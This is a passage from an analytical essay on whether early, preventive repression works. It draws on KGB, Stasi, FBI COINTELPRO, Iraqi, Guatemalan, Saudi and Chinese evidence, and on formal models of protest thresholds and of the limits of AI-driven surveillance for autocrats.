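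KGB warnings also reached people around the person warned. In about 42 percent of cases the KGB involved the public, for instance by having colleagues denounce the offender at a workplace meeting, which Cohn calls humiliating. Even a private talk could affect others, who noticed that a colleague no longer complained or told jokes. If each of the roughly 15,000 people warned in a year had 20 friends and colleagues who noticed, the KGB would have indirectly reached 300,000 people.

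Andropov was proud that only 150 of the more than 120,000 people the KGB had warned later stood trial, or about one in 800. Harrison notes that nobody can audit such figures, but that even a rate 50 times higher would compare well with reoffending rates in Western prison systems.

Reoffending is a poor measure of prevention, however. Someone who told a joke in a café might never have committed a state crime anyway, so the lack of a later trial proves little about whether the talk worked. People warned in 1974 had also had little time to reoffend when Andropov wrote. The 150 were only about 3 percent of the 4,879 people prosecuted over those eight years, so nearly everyone the KGB took to court had no recorded warning from that period. The KGB had no intention of warning some of them, and it had probably not noticed others in time.

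The timing also weakens Andropov's claim that warnings had reduced crime. Prosecutions fell from 5,413 in 1959–62 to 3,251 in 1963–66, a period for which he gave no figures on warnings. Stricter standards of evidence may explain part of that fall. Between 1967–70 and 1971–74, warnings rose by 8 percent but prosecutions hardly changed.

### Too few informers in the right places

In May 1972 a student named Romas Kalanta burned himself to death in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas, and two days of demonstrations followed. Harrison estimates that 3,000 to 3,500 people took part, equal to about one in 12 of the city's residents aged 15 to 24. Police arrested 400 on the first day, but the authorities formally punished only about 40. The KGB and the police gave warning talks to several hundred others.

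The talks had failed to prevent the protests but probably helped to contain them, since Lithuania stayed fairly quiet until 1988, when a mass movement emerged that led to independence in 1990. *Past, Present and Future*, a study of youth protest in the Baltic republics, notes that the Popular Fronts, which led the campaign, included many dissenters from earlier years. As with the Pankow peace circle, years of silence did not mean that the state had changed people's convictions.

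Talks made it much easier for the KGB to act on suspects, but it still had to know what people said in private. According to Nazrullaeva and Harrison, warnings were about twice as common per head in Lithuania as in the Soviet Union as a whole, but there were still fewer than 400 a year in a republic of three million. *Watching, Listening and Learning* (Hornsby, 2025) shows that the KGB's network of agents was thin. In 1959 the Lithuanian KGB had 2,904 agents, about one for every thousand inhabitants. Even in 1969, after a decade of expansion, it had only 20 agents at Kaunas Polytechnic, which had 8,000 students and more than a thousand academic staff.

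Many agents were also of little use. The KGB recruited 109 of its 195 agents in the Šiauliai area through compromising material, in effect blackmail, although its own guidance preferred patriotic volunteers. Of eight agents among the area's clergy, only two supplied information that officers thought worth attention. Each officer ran perhaps a dozen agents, close to the Stasi's average of 14. Some officers were under pressure to recruit, and in neighbouring Latvia the KGB hurriedly signed up agents at the end of each month to meet its targets.

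Of the six steps, collecting information limited the KGB most, especially information from people a suspect trusted. Its officers took every success as proof that they needed more agents. If an informer uncovered a secret student group, they concluded that other faculties must be hiding groups too. When phones and computers record private conversations, a service may not need an informer like the one Aulas's colleagues knew, and can then base a warning on the suspect's own messages.

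### COINTELPRO: preventing leaders and movements

The FBI worked under laws that protected much of what its targets did. In 1956 it began COINTELPRO, a secret "counterintelligence program" against the US Communist Party. It later extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups such as the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist organisations and the New Left (the student and anti-war movement of the 1960s). The term "counterintelligence" suggests work against foreign spies, and the Church Committee's report *COINTELPRO* (1976), from a Senate investigation led by Frank Church, calls it a misnomer for covert action at home.

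The FBI's stated aims were preventive. In August 1967 its headquarters told field offices to "expose, disrupt, misdirect, discredit, or otherwise neutralize" Black nationalist groups. The goals in a March 1968 memo included preventing the rise of a "messiah" who could unify the movement, stopping its leaders from gaining respectability and keeping young people from joining. The memo named Martin Luther King, who was assassinated a month later, as someone who could become such a figure.

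Field offices proposed operations and headquarters approved them one by one. The methods were very close to those in Mielke's Directive 1/76:

- Agents sent anonymous letters to damage marriages, jobs and friendships. In St. Louis they wrote to the husband of a white woman who was active in a civil rights group, accusing her of affairs with Black members. The couple separated, and the field office told headquarters that the letter had contributed.
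- Agents stirred up quarrels between groups. In January 1969 headquarters approved a letter to the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a Chicago gang, claiming that the Black Panthers planned to have him killed.
- Informers joined organisations and reported on them. Agents also spread false rumours that loyal members were informers, as the Stasi did with Siegfried Reiprich in Jena.

The Blackstone Rangers letter is hard to reconcile with the FBI's claim that it was preventing violence. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concludes that many victims were nonviolent and posed no threat to national security, and that the operations were "explicitly intended to deter citizens from joining groups".

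The FBI was a poor judge of whom to investigate. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, estimated that only 1.3 percent of the FBI's 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. Agents gained advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal, in only about 2 percent. COINTELPRO had ended by then, but the FBI still chose whom to investigate in much the same way.

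The FBI acted despite poor judgment. Deciding whether to approve operations held it back most, because any operation could embarrass the FBI if someone traced it. Headquarters approved about 2,370 operations in 15 years, roughly three a week. Senior Stasi officers also had to approve each plan, but the Stasi had no reason to fear an independent newspaper or an elected legislature at home.

### How Americans found out

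On the evening of 8 March 1971, activists calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents. They mailed copies to journalists and members of Congress. Attorney General John Mitchell urged the press not to publish, but *The Washington Post* ran a story on 24 March.

One FBI document encouraged agents to interview more New Left activists, because this would increase their paranoia and convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The FBI had far too few agents to watch activists that closely, so it relied on making them believe they might be watched at any time.

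Another document carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the programme in April 1971 to protect its secrecy, while still allowing for similar operations in individual cases. The NBC reporter Carl Stern asked the government what the word meant and sued under the Freedom of Information Act. He obtained the first documents in December 1973. A year later Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had also spied on Americans at home, and in January 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee.

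Congress and the Justice Department then imposed lasting restrictions. In 1976 the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, and Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that limited when the FBI could investigate domestic groups. A 1978 law required warrants for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the country. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) credits the Church Committee with helping to change surveillance of citizens from a routine, illegal practice into an exception under the law. Police continued to monitor protesters in other ways.

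The United States stopped COINTELPRO, but only after 15 years and partly by luck. The programme came to light because a few private citizens burgled an FBI office. Until then, Congress had not examined it in detail, no court had ruled against it, and no agent had exposed it. Afterwards, journalists were free to publish and sue, and senators could demand files and question officials. A service that used software in place of agents might have fewer potential witnesses, but it would still leave records that investigators could demand.

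### Iraq's school registers

The Ba'ath Party ruled Iraq from 1968 to 2003, under Saddam Hussein from 1979. Millions of pages of its records are now at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Lisa Blaydes, a political scientist at Stanford, drew on them for *State of Repression* (2018).

The records include registers of secondary school pupils, which list their political affiliation and their families' standing with the regime, including relatives who had died in its wars or whom it regarded as disloyal. While the KGB usually noticed people after they had said something, the Ba'ath Party recorded the backgrounds of whole classes of teenagers before most of them had done anything political.

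The registers solved part of the problem of collecting information, since teachers and party members were already in the schools, but they helped much less with judging it. A family's record is only a weak guide to what a teenager will do, much as relatives in the West were a weak sign of opposition in East Germany. Acting on that record can also create the hostility it is supposed to predict. The regime barred relatives of executed opponents from many jobs and colleges, so a boy whose uncle had been executed could develop a grievance of his own.

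Blaydes argues that how the regime punished people depended on the quality of its information. In places it knew well, such as Saddam's home region around Tikrit, it could identify individual suspects and punish only them. It had much poorer information about the Kurdish north and parts of the Shia south, where it more often punished families, villages or whole communities. Human Rights Watch estimates that Iraqi forces killed at least 50,000 Kurds, and possibly twice that number, in the Anfal campaign of 1988.

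Collective punishment could make opposition stronger. People who were punished because of their group had reason to rely on it and to protect its members from the state, which made it even harder for the government to get information. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, uprisings broke out across the south and the Kurdish north, and the government temporarily lost control of 14 of the country's 18 provinces.

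The regime was therefore limited most by its ability to collect reliable information about distant communities and to judge the people in them. It had plenty of force, but used it on people it could not tell apart. If Blaydes is right, better information might have reduced both the killing of bystanders and the number of revolts. If AI improved a similar regime's judgment, it could make repression less bloody and the regime harder to remove.

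### What the files leave out

Nazrullaeva and Harrison have surviving reports on about 54 percent of the people known to have received warnings in Lithuania in 1959–60, but only 17 percent for 1970–74, and none for the years between. Lithuania was also unusual, with a recent history of armed resistance and a large diaspora in the West, so KGB practice in Russia may have differed, although Moscow set the rules for both.

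The KGB archive contains evidence of gaps in the agency's knowledge, although Hornsby warns that the near-verbatim reports of private conversations in it can make the KGB seem to have known everything. By February 1964 the Lithuanian KGB had 28 unsolved investigations into what it considered especially dangerous state crimes. In 1968, more than a decade after prisoners had begun returning from the camps, it was still asking its local branches how many former prisoners lived in each district and how old they were. Antanas Kraujelis, the last major partisan leader in hiding, evaded the KGB for two decades.

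These were people and acts the KGB knew it had missed. The files cannot show how many others it never suspected, so nobody can calculate what share of the total its methods caught.

The Media burglary gives a rare view of what a service failed to find. The FBI gathered more than 30,000 pages on the case and closed it in 1976 without charging anyone. In 2014 several of the burglars identified themselves. One of them, Bonnie Raines, had visited the office before the break-in, posing as a student asking about jobs for women in the FBI. Agents remembered her and circulated a sketch, but they never learned her name.

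## Statistical studies of whether early repression works

Yuri Andropov's report gave figures on the people the KGB had warned, but none on similar people it had left alone. To measure whether early repression works, researchers need to compare similar places, groups or people that the police treated differently.

Such comparisons are hard to find because security services send more officers to places where they expect trouble. Towns with many secret police may therefore have many protests, even if every officer prevents some. Choulis and colleagues compared whole countries and found less protest in dictatorships that had a secret police organisation, but those countries also differed from the others in many other ways. Other researchers have looked within single countries for accidents of administration, timing or weather that changed how much repression people faced.

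### Informers, officers and the people around them

The density of Stasi informers in East Germany varied between regions by administrative accident, so neighbouring areas on either side of a district border could have similar histories and economies but different numbers of informers. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared such areas after reunification in 1990. People in areas where there had been more informers had persistently less trust in each other and in institutions, and they also earned less.

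The method works best if informers were the only important difference at a border, but East German districts also had their own party leaderships, which may account for some of the gap. The study measures lasting harm to society, not opposition. Low trust should make protest harder to organise, since organisers have to rely on each other, but data from after 1990 cannot show how many protests the informers prevented before then.

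In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) compared the number of secret police officers in each of the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Poland, with 276 protests that the trade union Solidarity and its allies organised there between 1980 and 1986. They also measured resistance to the unpaid "voluntary" work that the communist government expected citizens to do on Saturdays. Many people turned up only to sign the attendance list, and Hager and Krakowski treated a low value of Saturday work per head as a sign of sabotage.

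Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations more protest, depending on the method, and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies, here between municipalities and years.) Former dissidents' testimonies suggest that surveillance increased protest by making people angry and by giving them a reason to prove that they were not informers. When Kazimierz Świtoń tried to join a Catholic group in Katowice in 1977, its members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike. He agreed, and they let him in. Sabotage probably fell because Solidarity kept its members disciplined to avoid giving the government an excuse to use force.

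The police may have sent more officers to places where workers were striking. To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski looked at Catholic priests. From the late 1940s onwards, the secret police pressured some priests into informing, and these priests helped to recruit other informers. The Church decided where priests served, mostly to fill vacancies, so a town could end up with more surveillance because its priest happened to be vulnerable to blackmail, whatever its residents thought of the government.

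This analysis at first seemed to confirm that surveillance increased protest. But in 2024, Hager and Krakowski published a correction because they had left the control variables out of the second stage of the calculation. With the controls included, the estimated effect on protest fell from 0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations per officer and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on sabotage became stronger. They still think surveillance increased protest, because they have other evidence and the corrected analysis covers only 216 municipalities.

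The study is therefore weaker evidence of backlash than its title suggests. The margin of error around the corrected estimate runs from about −0.06 to 0.14, so an additional officer may have had no effect on protest or increased it moderately, but is unlikely to have reduced it much.

### Before and after a group goes public

Guatemala's police records show in more detail what the police acted against. The country had a civil war from 1960 to 1996, and in 2005 investigators came across the National Police's archive in Guatemala City. *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (Sullivan 2016) uses the archive to compare repression of the hidden work of building an organisation, such as holding meetings, training participants and raising money, with repression of protests already under way.

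Sullivan found that dissent declined significantly after the police acted against hidden organising, but escalated after they acted against open protest. A related article, *Undermining Resistance* (Sullivan 2016), used confidential police records from 1975 to 1985 to show that the police knew hidden organising mattered. They looked for the activities that new groups need to get started, and directed this early repression specifically at groups with radical demands.

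One likely reason is that a new group depends on a few people. If the police arrest the person who finds meeting rooms and collects money, the others may not know how to continue. A movement that has already brought crowds onto the streets can usually replace its leaders, and its supporters are watching when the police attack.

One reason for caution is that a group that hid more carefully after a raid would look the same in the files as one that had dissolved. Another is that the police tended to face open protest when a conflict was already growing, so some of the escalation might have happened anyway. Sullivan tried to address this by using reports from human rights organisations to find variation in repression that local dissent had not caused, and discusses the strengths and weaknesses of that approach.

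Guatemala was also an extreme case. A truth commission estimated that more than 200,000 people were killed or disappeared in the war, most of them by the state. Dissent may have declined because organisers were dead or their friends expected to be next, so the study is weak evidence on whether milder measures, such as the KGB's warning talks, have the same effect.

### Making an example of famous critics

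Saudi Arabia used prison to silence people who were already well known. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Pan and Siegel, 2020), which Karpa and colleagues summarise, studies these arrests. Pan and Siegel searched news and human rights reports and found 49 prominent Saudis whom the government had imprisoned over their online activity between 2010 and January 2017, of whom 36 still had active Twitter accounts. They collected more than 300 million tweets and asked Arabic speakers to rate samples on a scale from −1 to 1, according to whether they criticised or supported the government.

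The arrests worked on the people arrested. For the 25 people the government had released by the time of the study, the average rating of their tweets about the regime rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. One liberal activist who had defended the Arab Spring revolutions later praised Prince Mohammed bin Salman's clarity of vision. The critics also tweeted less, and almost stopped mentioning protests or other collective action. After a year they were critical again, but less than before.

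The arrests did not have this effect on other people, whom Pan and Siegel divided into three groups:

- **Followers.** These were people who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to the arrested critics. They did not engage with them any less after the arrests. The average number of retweets per tweet rose from 13 in the year before arrest to 60 in the year after release.
- **The wider public.** Google searches for the critics' names jumped after the arrests and soon returned to normal.
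- **Similar critics who stayed free.** Pan and Siegel matched the arrested critics with 14 others who held similar views and had large followings. These critics went on tweeting as often and as critically as before.

The study provides mixed evidence that repression creates backlash, though people often cite it for that claim. Followers' own tweets became more critical after the arrests, but the change was not consistently statistically significant. The evidence that the arrests failed to deter others is much stronger.

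Even that finding has limits. To measure changes in tone, Pan and Siegel sampled about 30,000 followers who had engaged with a critic both before and after the arrest, so they left out anyone too frightened to engage again. There were probably few such people, since overall engagement held up even among those who had been active before. Some of the critics who stayed free may also have felt safer because they could leave the country. One later held a post at Harvard, and another went into exile.

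Forty-nine arrests in seven years posed almost no risk to an ordinary user in Saudi Arabia, where around 41 percent of people used Twitter. The KGB, by comparison, warned roughly 15,000 people a year, most of them unknown to the public. Since 2017 the Saudi government has made much broader arrests, and its agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi abroad, so the study describes an earlier and more selective period of repression.

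### Digital surveillance in Chinese counties

China provides the best data on what happens when a government replaces some human surveillance with technology. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu considers a ruler who can buy support or arrest opponents. A ruler who cannot tell radicals from moderates has to spend money on everyone, for example through welfare, so that moderates have no reason to join the radicals. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, arresting them is cheaper. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous public services.

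Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different counties at different times. The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in counties that had the system with changes in counties that didn't, so constant differences between counties don't affect the result.

The project's first phase connected population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. In prefectures that had completed it by 2005, county spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than elsewhere, depending on the method. On average, these counties spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than if they had followed the trend elsewhere. Welfare spending may still have risen, but more slowly. The losses across other budgets were about 60 percent larger than the gain in security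 spending, so a shift of money to the police would not fully explain them.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu compared these with other counties, using 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more political prisoners per county per year. The average was 0.13, so this is nearly a doubling, but it amounts to only about 60 more recorded prisoners a year across all the pilot counties.

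The difference had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The second explanation would support Anastasopoulos and Lian's view that searching for warning signs becomes less useful once people know what the police are looking for.

The study shows that surveillance led to more repression, but not that it identified the right people. Arrests would also rise if the police saw more and became less tolerant. The database contains only people whose cases human rights organisations heard about, so it would miss a quiet warning to an unknown student. The spending results also have a weakness. Xu identified the prefectures that had finished the first phase from a list of about 40 that the Ministry of Public Security had praised for excellent work,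 and their police may have been unusually ambitious in other ways. Before 2006, however, their spending had followed much the same trend as elsewhere.

To study whether surveillance reduces unrest, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had awarded about 28,000 of the contracts to firms that make facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more of this technology in the next quarter, and also bought more cameras.

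Police in China buy facial-recognition AI where there has been unrest, so a simple comparison between places would make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore used differences in the weather, since a thunderstorm may decide whether a crowd gathers in a particular city when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. They found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the police were using the technology and that the result did not just reflect local wealth.

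Beraja and colleagues also found that agencies that had bought more of this AI later hired fewer police, and that a larger share of the new staff had skilled desk jobs. This is early evidence for one of Amodei's concerns, that AI may reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. Demand from the police also helped the companies. Within two years of a first contract in a prefecture with high unrest, a firm was producing about 49 percent more software, including commercial products.

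The unrest data are the study's main weakness. They come from software that counts events in news articles, and only about a quarter of the events were protests, while the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors do not generally suppress reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia are very similar. But police with better surveillance might also become better at keeping protests out of the news, which would look the same in the data as preventing them.

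It is also unclear how facial recognition reduced unrest. The police may have used it to find participants afterwards, or people may have stayed home because they saw the cameras. Either way, the study does not show that the technology found opponents whom nobody suspected. The data stop in 2020, before security services could use today's language models to read what people write.

### How people react to being watched by machines

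The Polish results suggest that surveillance may provoke people when they notice it. Machines are easier to overlook than informers, and they do not turn friends against each other. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) tested this by giving college students in two regions of China different information about surveillance operations. Digital surveillance damaged their trust in other people less than in-person surveillance did. If this is true more generally, a government could now watch people closely without causing the social damage that Lichter and colleagues found in East Germany.

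Digital surveillance may also lose its effect over time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that people follow rules more closely when they know about monitoring, partly from self-restraint and partly because they watch each other, but that this effect weakens as they get used to monitoring and revise their estimate of how risky it is to break the rules.

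People may react differently once they learn what the surveillance is for. Chen and Zhan's *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) used two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people to study how awareness of the state's intentions affects acceptance of four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public areas. Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* used an experiment and 50 interviews to study how people feel when they learn about control that the state normally conceals. Both teams treat public ignorance as part of why people accept digital control.

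All such surveys are subject to the self-censorship they are meant to study, because people who have just read about government surveillance have good reason to be careful about what they tell a researcher.

### Precision, visibility and timing

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they examine different kinds of repression. The table compares them on three features that might explain the results.

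| Case | Whom the state targeted | Before open protest? | Could others see it? | Effect on opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, hidden organising | New groups | Yes | Less easily | Fell |
| Guatemala, open protest | Protests under way | No | Yes | Rose |
| Saudi Arabia | Famous individuals | No, they were already speaking out | Yes | Fell among those arrested, but not among others |
| Poland | Whole communities | Partly | Often | No clear fall in protest, less sabotage |
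| China, facial recognition | People in view of cameras | Partly | Cameras yes, their use mostly not | Less unrest |

How precisely a government targets its critics explains the least about whether early repression works. Blaydes's work on Iraq suggests that precision helps a government avoid making new enemies. But Saudi Arabia arrested its actual critics, and others kept criticising it. Precise repression can even reassure everyone else. If the police arrest only famous critics, a student with 200 followers may reasonably conclude that she is safe.

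Visible repression angers supporters, but it also makes people more aware of their own risk. Pan and Siegel think arrests of Saudi celebrities did little to change how ordinary users saw theirs. They expect less backlash where governments also arrest ordinary users, as China did in 2013, when police detained a middle school student. This fits the experience of the KGB, whose officers warned factory workers and students about jokes that many of their friends had also told, so the friends could easily imagine being next.

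Deterrence by example therefore seems to depend on whether the audience can identify with the victim. A government can use this by publicising a few representative cases and hiding the rest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* describes this as an option for dictators who want to deter people without revealing how much opposition or surveillance there is.

The evidence on timing is the most direct, because Sullivan compared early and late repression by the same police force in Guatemala. But early repression is usually also less visible, since few outsiders know about a meeting in a private flat. The Guatemalan results could therefore be due to secrecy as much as to timing. To separate the two, researchers would need cases in which the police acted early and in public, or late and in secret. The KGB's workplace denunciations were early and public, but there is no comparison group for measuring their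 effect.

Precision matters indirectly, because the police cannot act early unless they know where to look. In Guatemala they had to find meetings, training sessions or fundraisers. If AI could reliably detect these from people's messages, more governments could act at the stage when repression seems to work best, and fewer people would notice the repression.

Some of these effects were short-lived. Arrested Saudis became critical again within a year, the difference in arrests between Chinese counties with and without cameras had disappeared by 2017, and Chen and Zhan found that compliance fades. A government that relies on deterrence may therefore have to keep renewing it. The damage to society can last longer than the fear, as in East Germany, where the loss of trust persisted after the Stasi was gone.

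## Formal arguments about prediction, fear and obedience

Police in Guatemala weakened the opposition most when they broke up groups early. Their records do not show why stopping a few people can prevent a large protest, or how police could identify those people among millions. Social scientists have studied both questions with simplified models, which leave out most of what happens in a real country but make it easier to see which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

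### How one arrest can prevent a protest

Timur Kuran's account of why revolutions surprise everyone builds on the work of the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In 1978, Granovetter used "threshold" to mean the number of others a person needs to see in a crowd before joining it.

In a hypothetical group of ten people who all dislike their government, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be protesting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 goes to the square alone, and the person with threshold 1 joins them. There are now two protesters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are there.

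If the police detain the person with threshold 1 the night before, the person with threshold 0 still goes out, but the next person needs to see two protesters and sees only one. Everybody else stays at home, and the protest shrinks from ten people to one. Detaining the person with threshold 5 instead would have left five protesters, and detaining the person with threshold 9 would have left nine. An arrest near the start of the chain shrinks the protest much more than one near the end, which fits the difference between early and late repression in Guatemala.

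The person with threshold 1 may not look important. She could be a student who would never protest alone but would not let a friend go alone. Until the day of the protest, she behaves like the person with threshold 9. Both hide their opinion of the government, which is called preference falsification, and an officer who learned their real opinions would learn only that both dislike it. A threshold describes what someone would do in a situation that has not yet happened, and the student may not know her own.

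The police also cannot judge the danger from the general mood. The average threshold in the group of ten is 4.5. If the person with threshold 1 becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others to protest first, the average rises to 4.6 and the protest shrinks from ten people to one. No opinion poll would pick up the difference, even if everybody answered honestly.

The example exaggerates what a single arrest can do, because each threshold belongs to only one person. Suppose instead that there are 20 people, two at each threshold. If the police detain one of the two people with threshold 1, the other 19 all protest. To prevent a large protest, the police would have to detain both people with threshold 0, or all four people with thresholds of 1 and 2. A large and discontented population has many people at every threshold, so the police would have to remove nearly everyone who is willing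 to protest early. Early arrests should therefore work much better against small groups than against a movement like the one in Leipzig in 1989.

Arrests can also change the thresholds of people who hear about them. If the arrest in the group of ten frightens the others, so that each wants one more companion than before, even the person with threshold 0 stays at home. If it angers them, so that each needs one fewer, all nine protest. The model cannot predict which reaction will prevail, and the studies of Saudi Arabia and Poland suggest that the reaction varies.

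### The rare-event problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that police who screen everyone for signs of opposition run into trouble because real opponents are rare. In a country of 10 million people with 1,000 real opponents, a test that is right about 99 percent of opponents and 99 percent of everyone else would flag 990 opponents and 99,990 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real opponents, would be about 1 percent.

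Calling such a test "99 percent accurate" makes it sound better than it is, because software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99 percent of this population.

The police can require stronger evidence before flagging someone. The first row of the table repeats the example, and the other two use invented figures to show the usual pattern.

| Setting | Opponents found | Opponents missed | Others flagged | Precision |
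|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: flags 99% of opponents, 1% of others | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Stricter: flags 60% of opponents, 0.1% of others | 600 | 400 | 9,999 | 6% |
| Strictest: flags 30% of opponents, 0.01% of others | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 23% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the threshold for suspicion is low, the police anger many harmless people and miss real leads among the false ones. If it is high, they leave organisers free and may believe that the country is calmer than it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between low and high thresholds, which they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials, whose careers depend on keeping order, tighten control around sensitive dates, and the central government loosens it abruptly when public anger grows. Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy in 2022.

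They also argue that better AI can never remove the dilemma, and that no amount of processing power "can change this arithmetic of rare events". This is true only if the test's accuracy stays the same. If better software wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000, it would flag about 100 of them along with the 990 opponents, so about 91 percent of the people flagged would be opponents.

The main disagreement is over whether anyone can build such a test for political intentions. Anastasopoulos and Lian have good reasons to doubt it. One is that people stop showing the signs that police watch for, so software trained on last year's dissidents may be poor at identifying this year's. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The threshold model gives another reason for doubt, since some of the people the police would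 most like to find have not yet decided to do anything.

### Second tests and narrower searches

A competent police force would not arrest people after a single test. The Stasi and the KGB both checked suspicions in stages, and a modern service could do the same with software. If a second test is also 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it would flag 980 of the 990 opponents and only about 1,000 of the 99,990 others. Precision would rise to about 50 percent, and a third such test would raise it to 99 percent.

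This result depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose that every later test also flags a tenth of the people whom the first test wrongly flagged, because of circumstances like those of the piano teacher who gives lessons in a dissident's flat. About 10,000 harmless people then remain on the list however often the police repeat the procedure, and precision never reaches 9 percent. Tests that use the same phone records or messages are likely to make the same mistakes. Police would gain more from a different source of information, such as an informer who knows that the teacher is there to give lessons.

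The police can also look where opponents are more common. At a university with 10,000 students, of whom one in 100 is a real opponent, the original test finds 99 opponents and wrongly flags 99 other students, so its precision is 50 percent. The Stasi's focal areas had the same advantage, but with this approach the police learn nothing about people elsewhere.

A regime may also find the false alarms manageable. If an officer needed one working day to check each of the 100,980 people on the original list, about 460 officers could check them all in a year. The Stasi, in a somewhat larger country, had more than 25 times as many officers just to run its informers. Such checks would be superficial, but a language model could do much of the first reading.

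False alarms can also suit a ruler who governs by fear, because fear can work despite low precision. In the example, nearly everyone on the list is harmless, but an opponent has a 99 percent chance of coming under suspicion, compared with 1 percent for an ordinary citizen. A student thinking of starting a group is therefore almost certain to attract attention if she does.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people with no interest in politics learn that obedience does not keep them safe. One person in 100 would be on the list, so someone with 200 acquaintances would know about two of them. How angry this makes people probably depends on what happens to those on the list. The KGB's warnings did not provoke much visible unrest. But in a country of 10 million, warning everyone on this list would mean 100,000 warnings, more than four-fifths as many as the KGB gave in eight years in the whole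 Soviet Union. Saddam Hussein's government punished whole communities, which seems to have made opposition stronger.

The rare-event argument is therefore strong evidence that AI cannot identify exactly who a government's future opponents are, but much weaker evidence that an inaccurate system would fail to keep that government in power.

### Disagreement is common, organising is not

The rare-event problem hardly affects Amodei's claim that a powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with a government, because disagreement is often common. If three in ten people in the country of 10 million privately oppose the government, the same 99 percent accurate test correctly lists 2.97 million of them and wrongly lists 70,000 others, so almost 98 percent of the names are right.

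However, a list of three million names is not much help in deciding whom to detain. In the threshold example, all ten people dislike the government, so all ten would be on such a list. A ruler could still use it to refuse people jobs or university places, as Iraq's Ba'ath Party did with the relatives of executed opponents, because this does not require predicting who will protest.

Amodei also expects AI to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming" and stamp them out before they grow. This claim is more convincing because it is about groups. People who organise leave more traces than people who merely disagree, since they have to contact each other, agree on a place to meet and perhaps collect money. Software that could read most messages might notice that several strangers had begun to write to each other every day, without having to guess anyone's opinions from their silence.

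Anastasopoulos and Lian expect organisers to respond by meeting in person or leaving their phones at home. But Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, and might even make sense of in-person conversations if a government could place or take over enough recording devices. He thinks defences will work only for people with comparably powerful AI, which citizens of a dictatorship would not have.

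The two sides are partly talking about different technology. Anastasopoulos and Lian discuss prediction systems like those that police already use, while Amodei has in mind the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But even such a system could only estimate how a person would behave in a crisis, perhaps from who signed an earlier petition first. It would have little evidence about people who have never had a chance to show such courage.

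Amodei has a stake in some of his conclusions. He argues that democracies need powerful AI to resist autocracies, and his company supplies AI to the intelligence and defence services of the United States and its allies. But he also lists AI companies among those who might misuse the technology.

### Training data from frightened people

The calculations so far have taken the test's accuracy as given. Its accuracy depends partly on the examples used to train the software, and a dictatorship may not have good ones. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more repression there is, the less useful information the data contain, because people who fear punishment censor themselves. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

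Yang tested the idea on ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a Chinese social media company's model for scoring posts' political sensitivity. Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) reports that giving the model more posts from the same censored environment hardly improved it. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely, made it significantly more accurate. An abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), says that accuracy fell as previous censorship and repression increased.

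The weakness matters most in a crisis. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, explained why to Truex in a 2026 interview, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* When people suddenly start saying things they had kept to themselves, the software has few examples of such language and may fail to recognise it.

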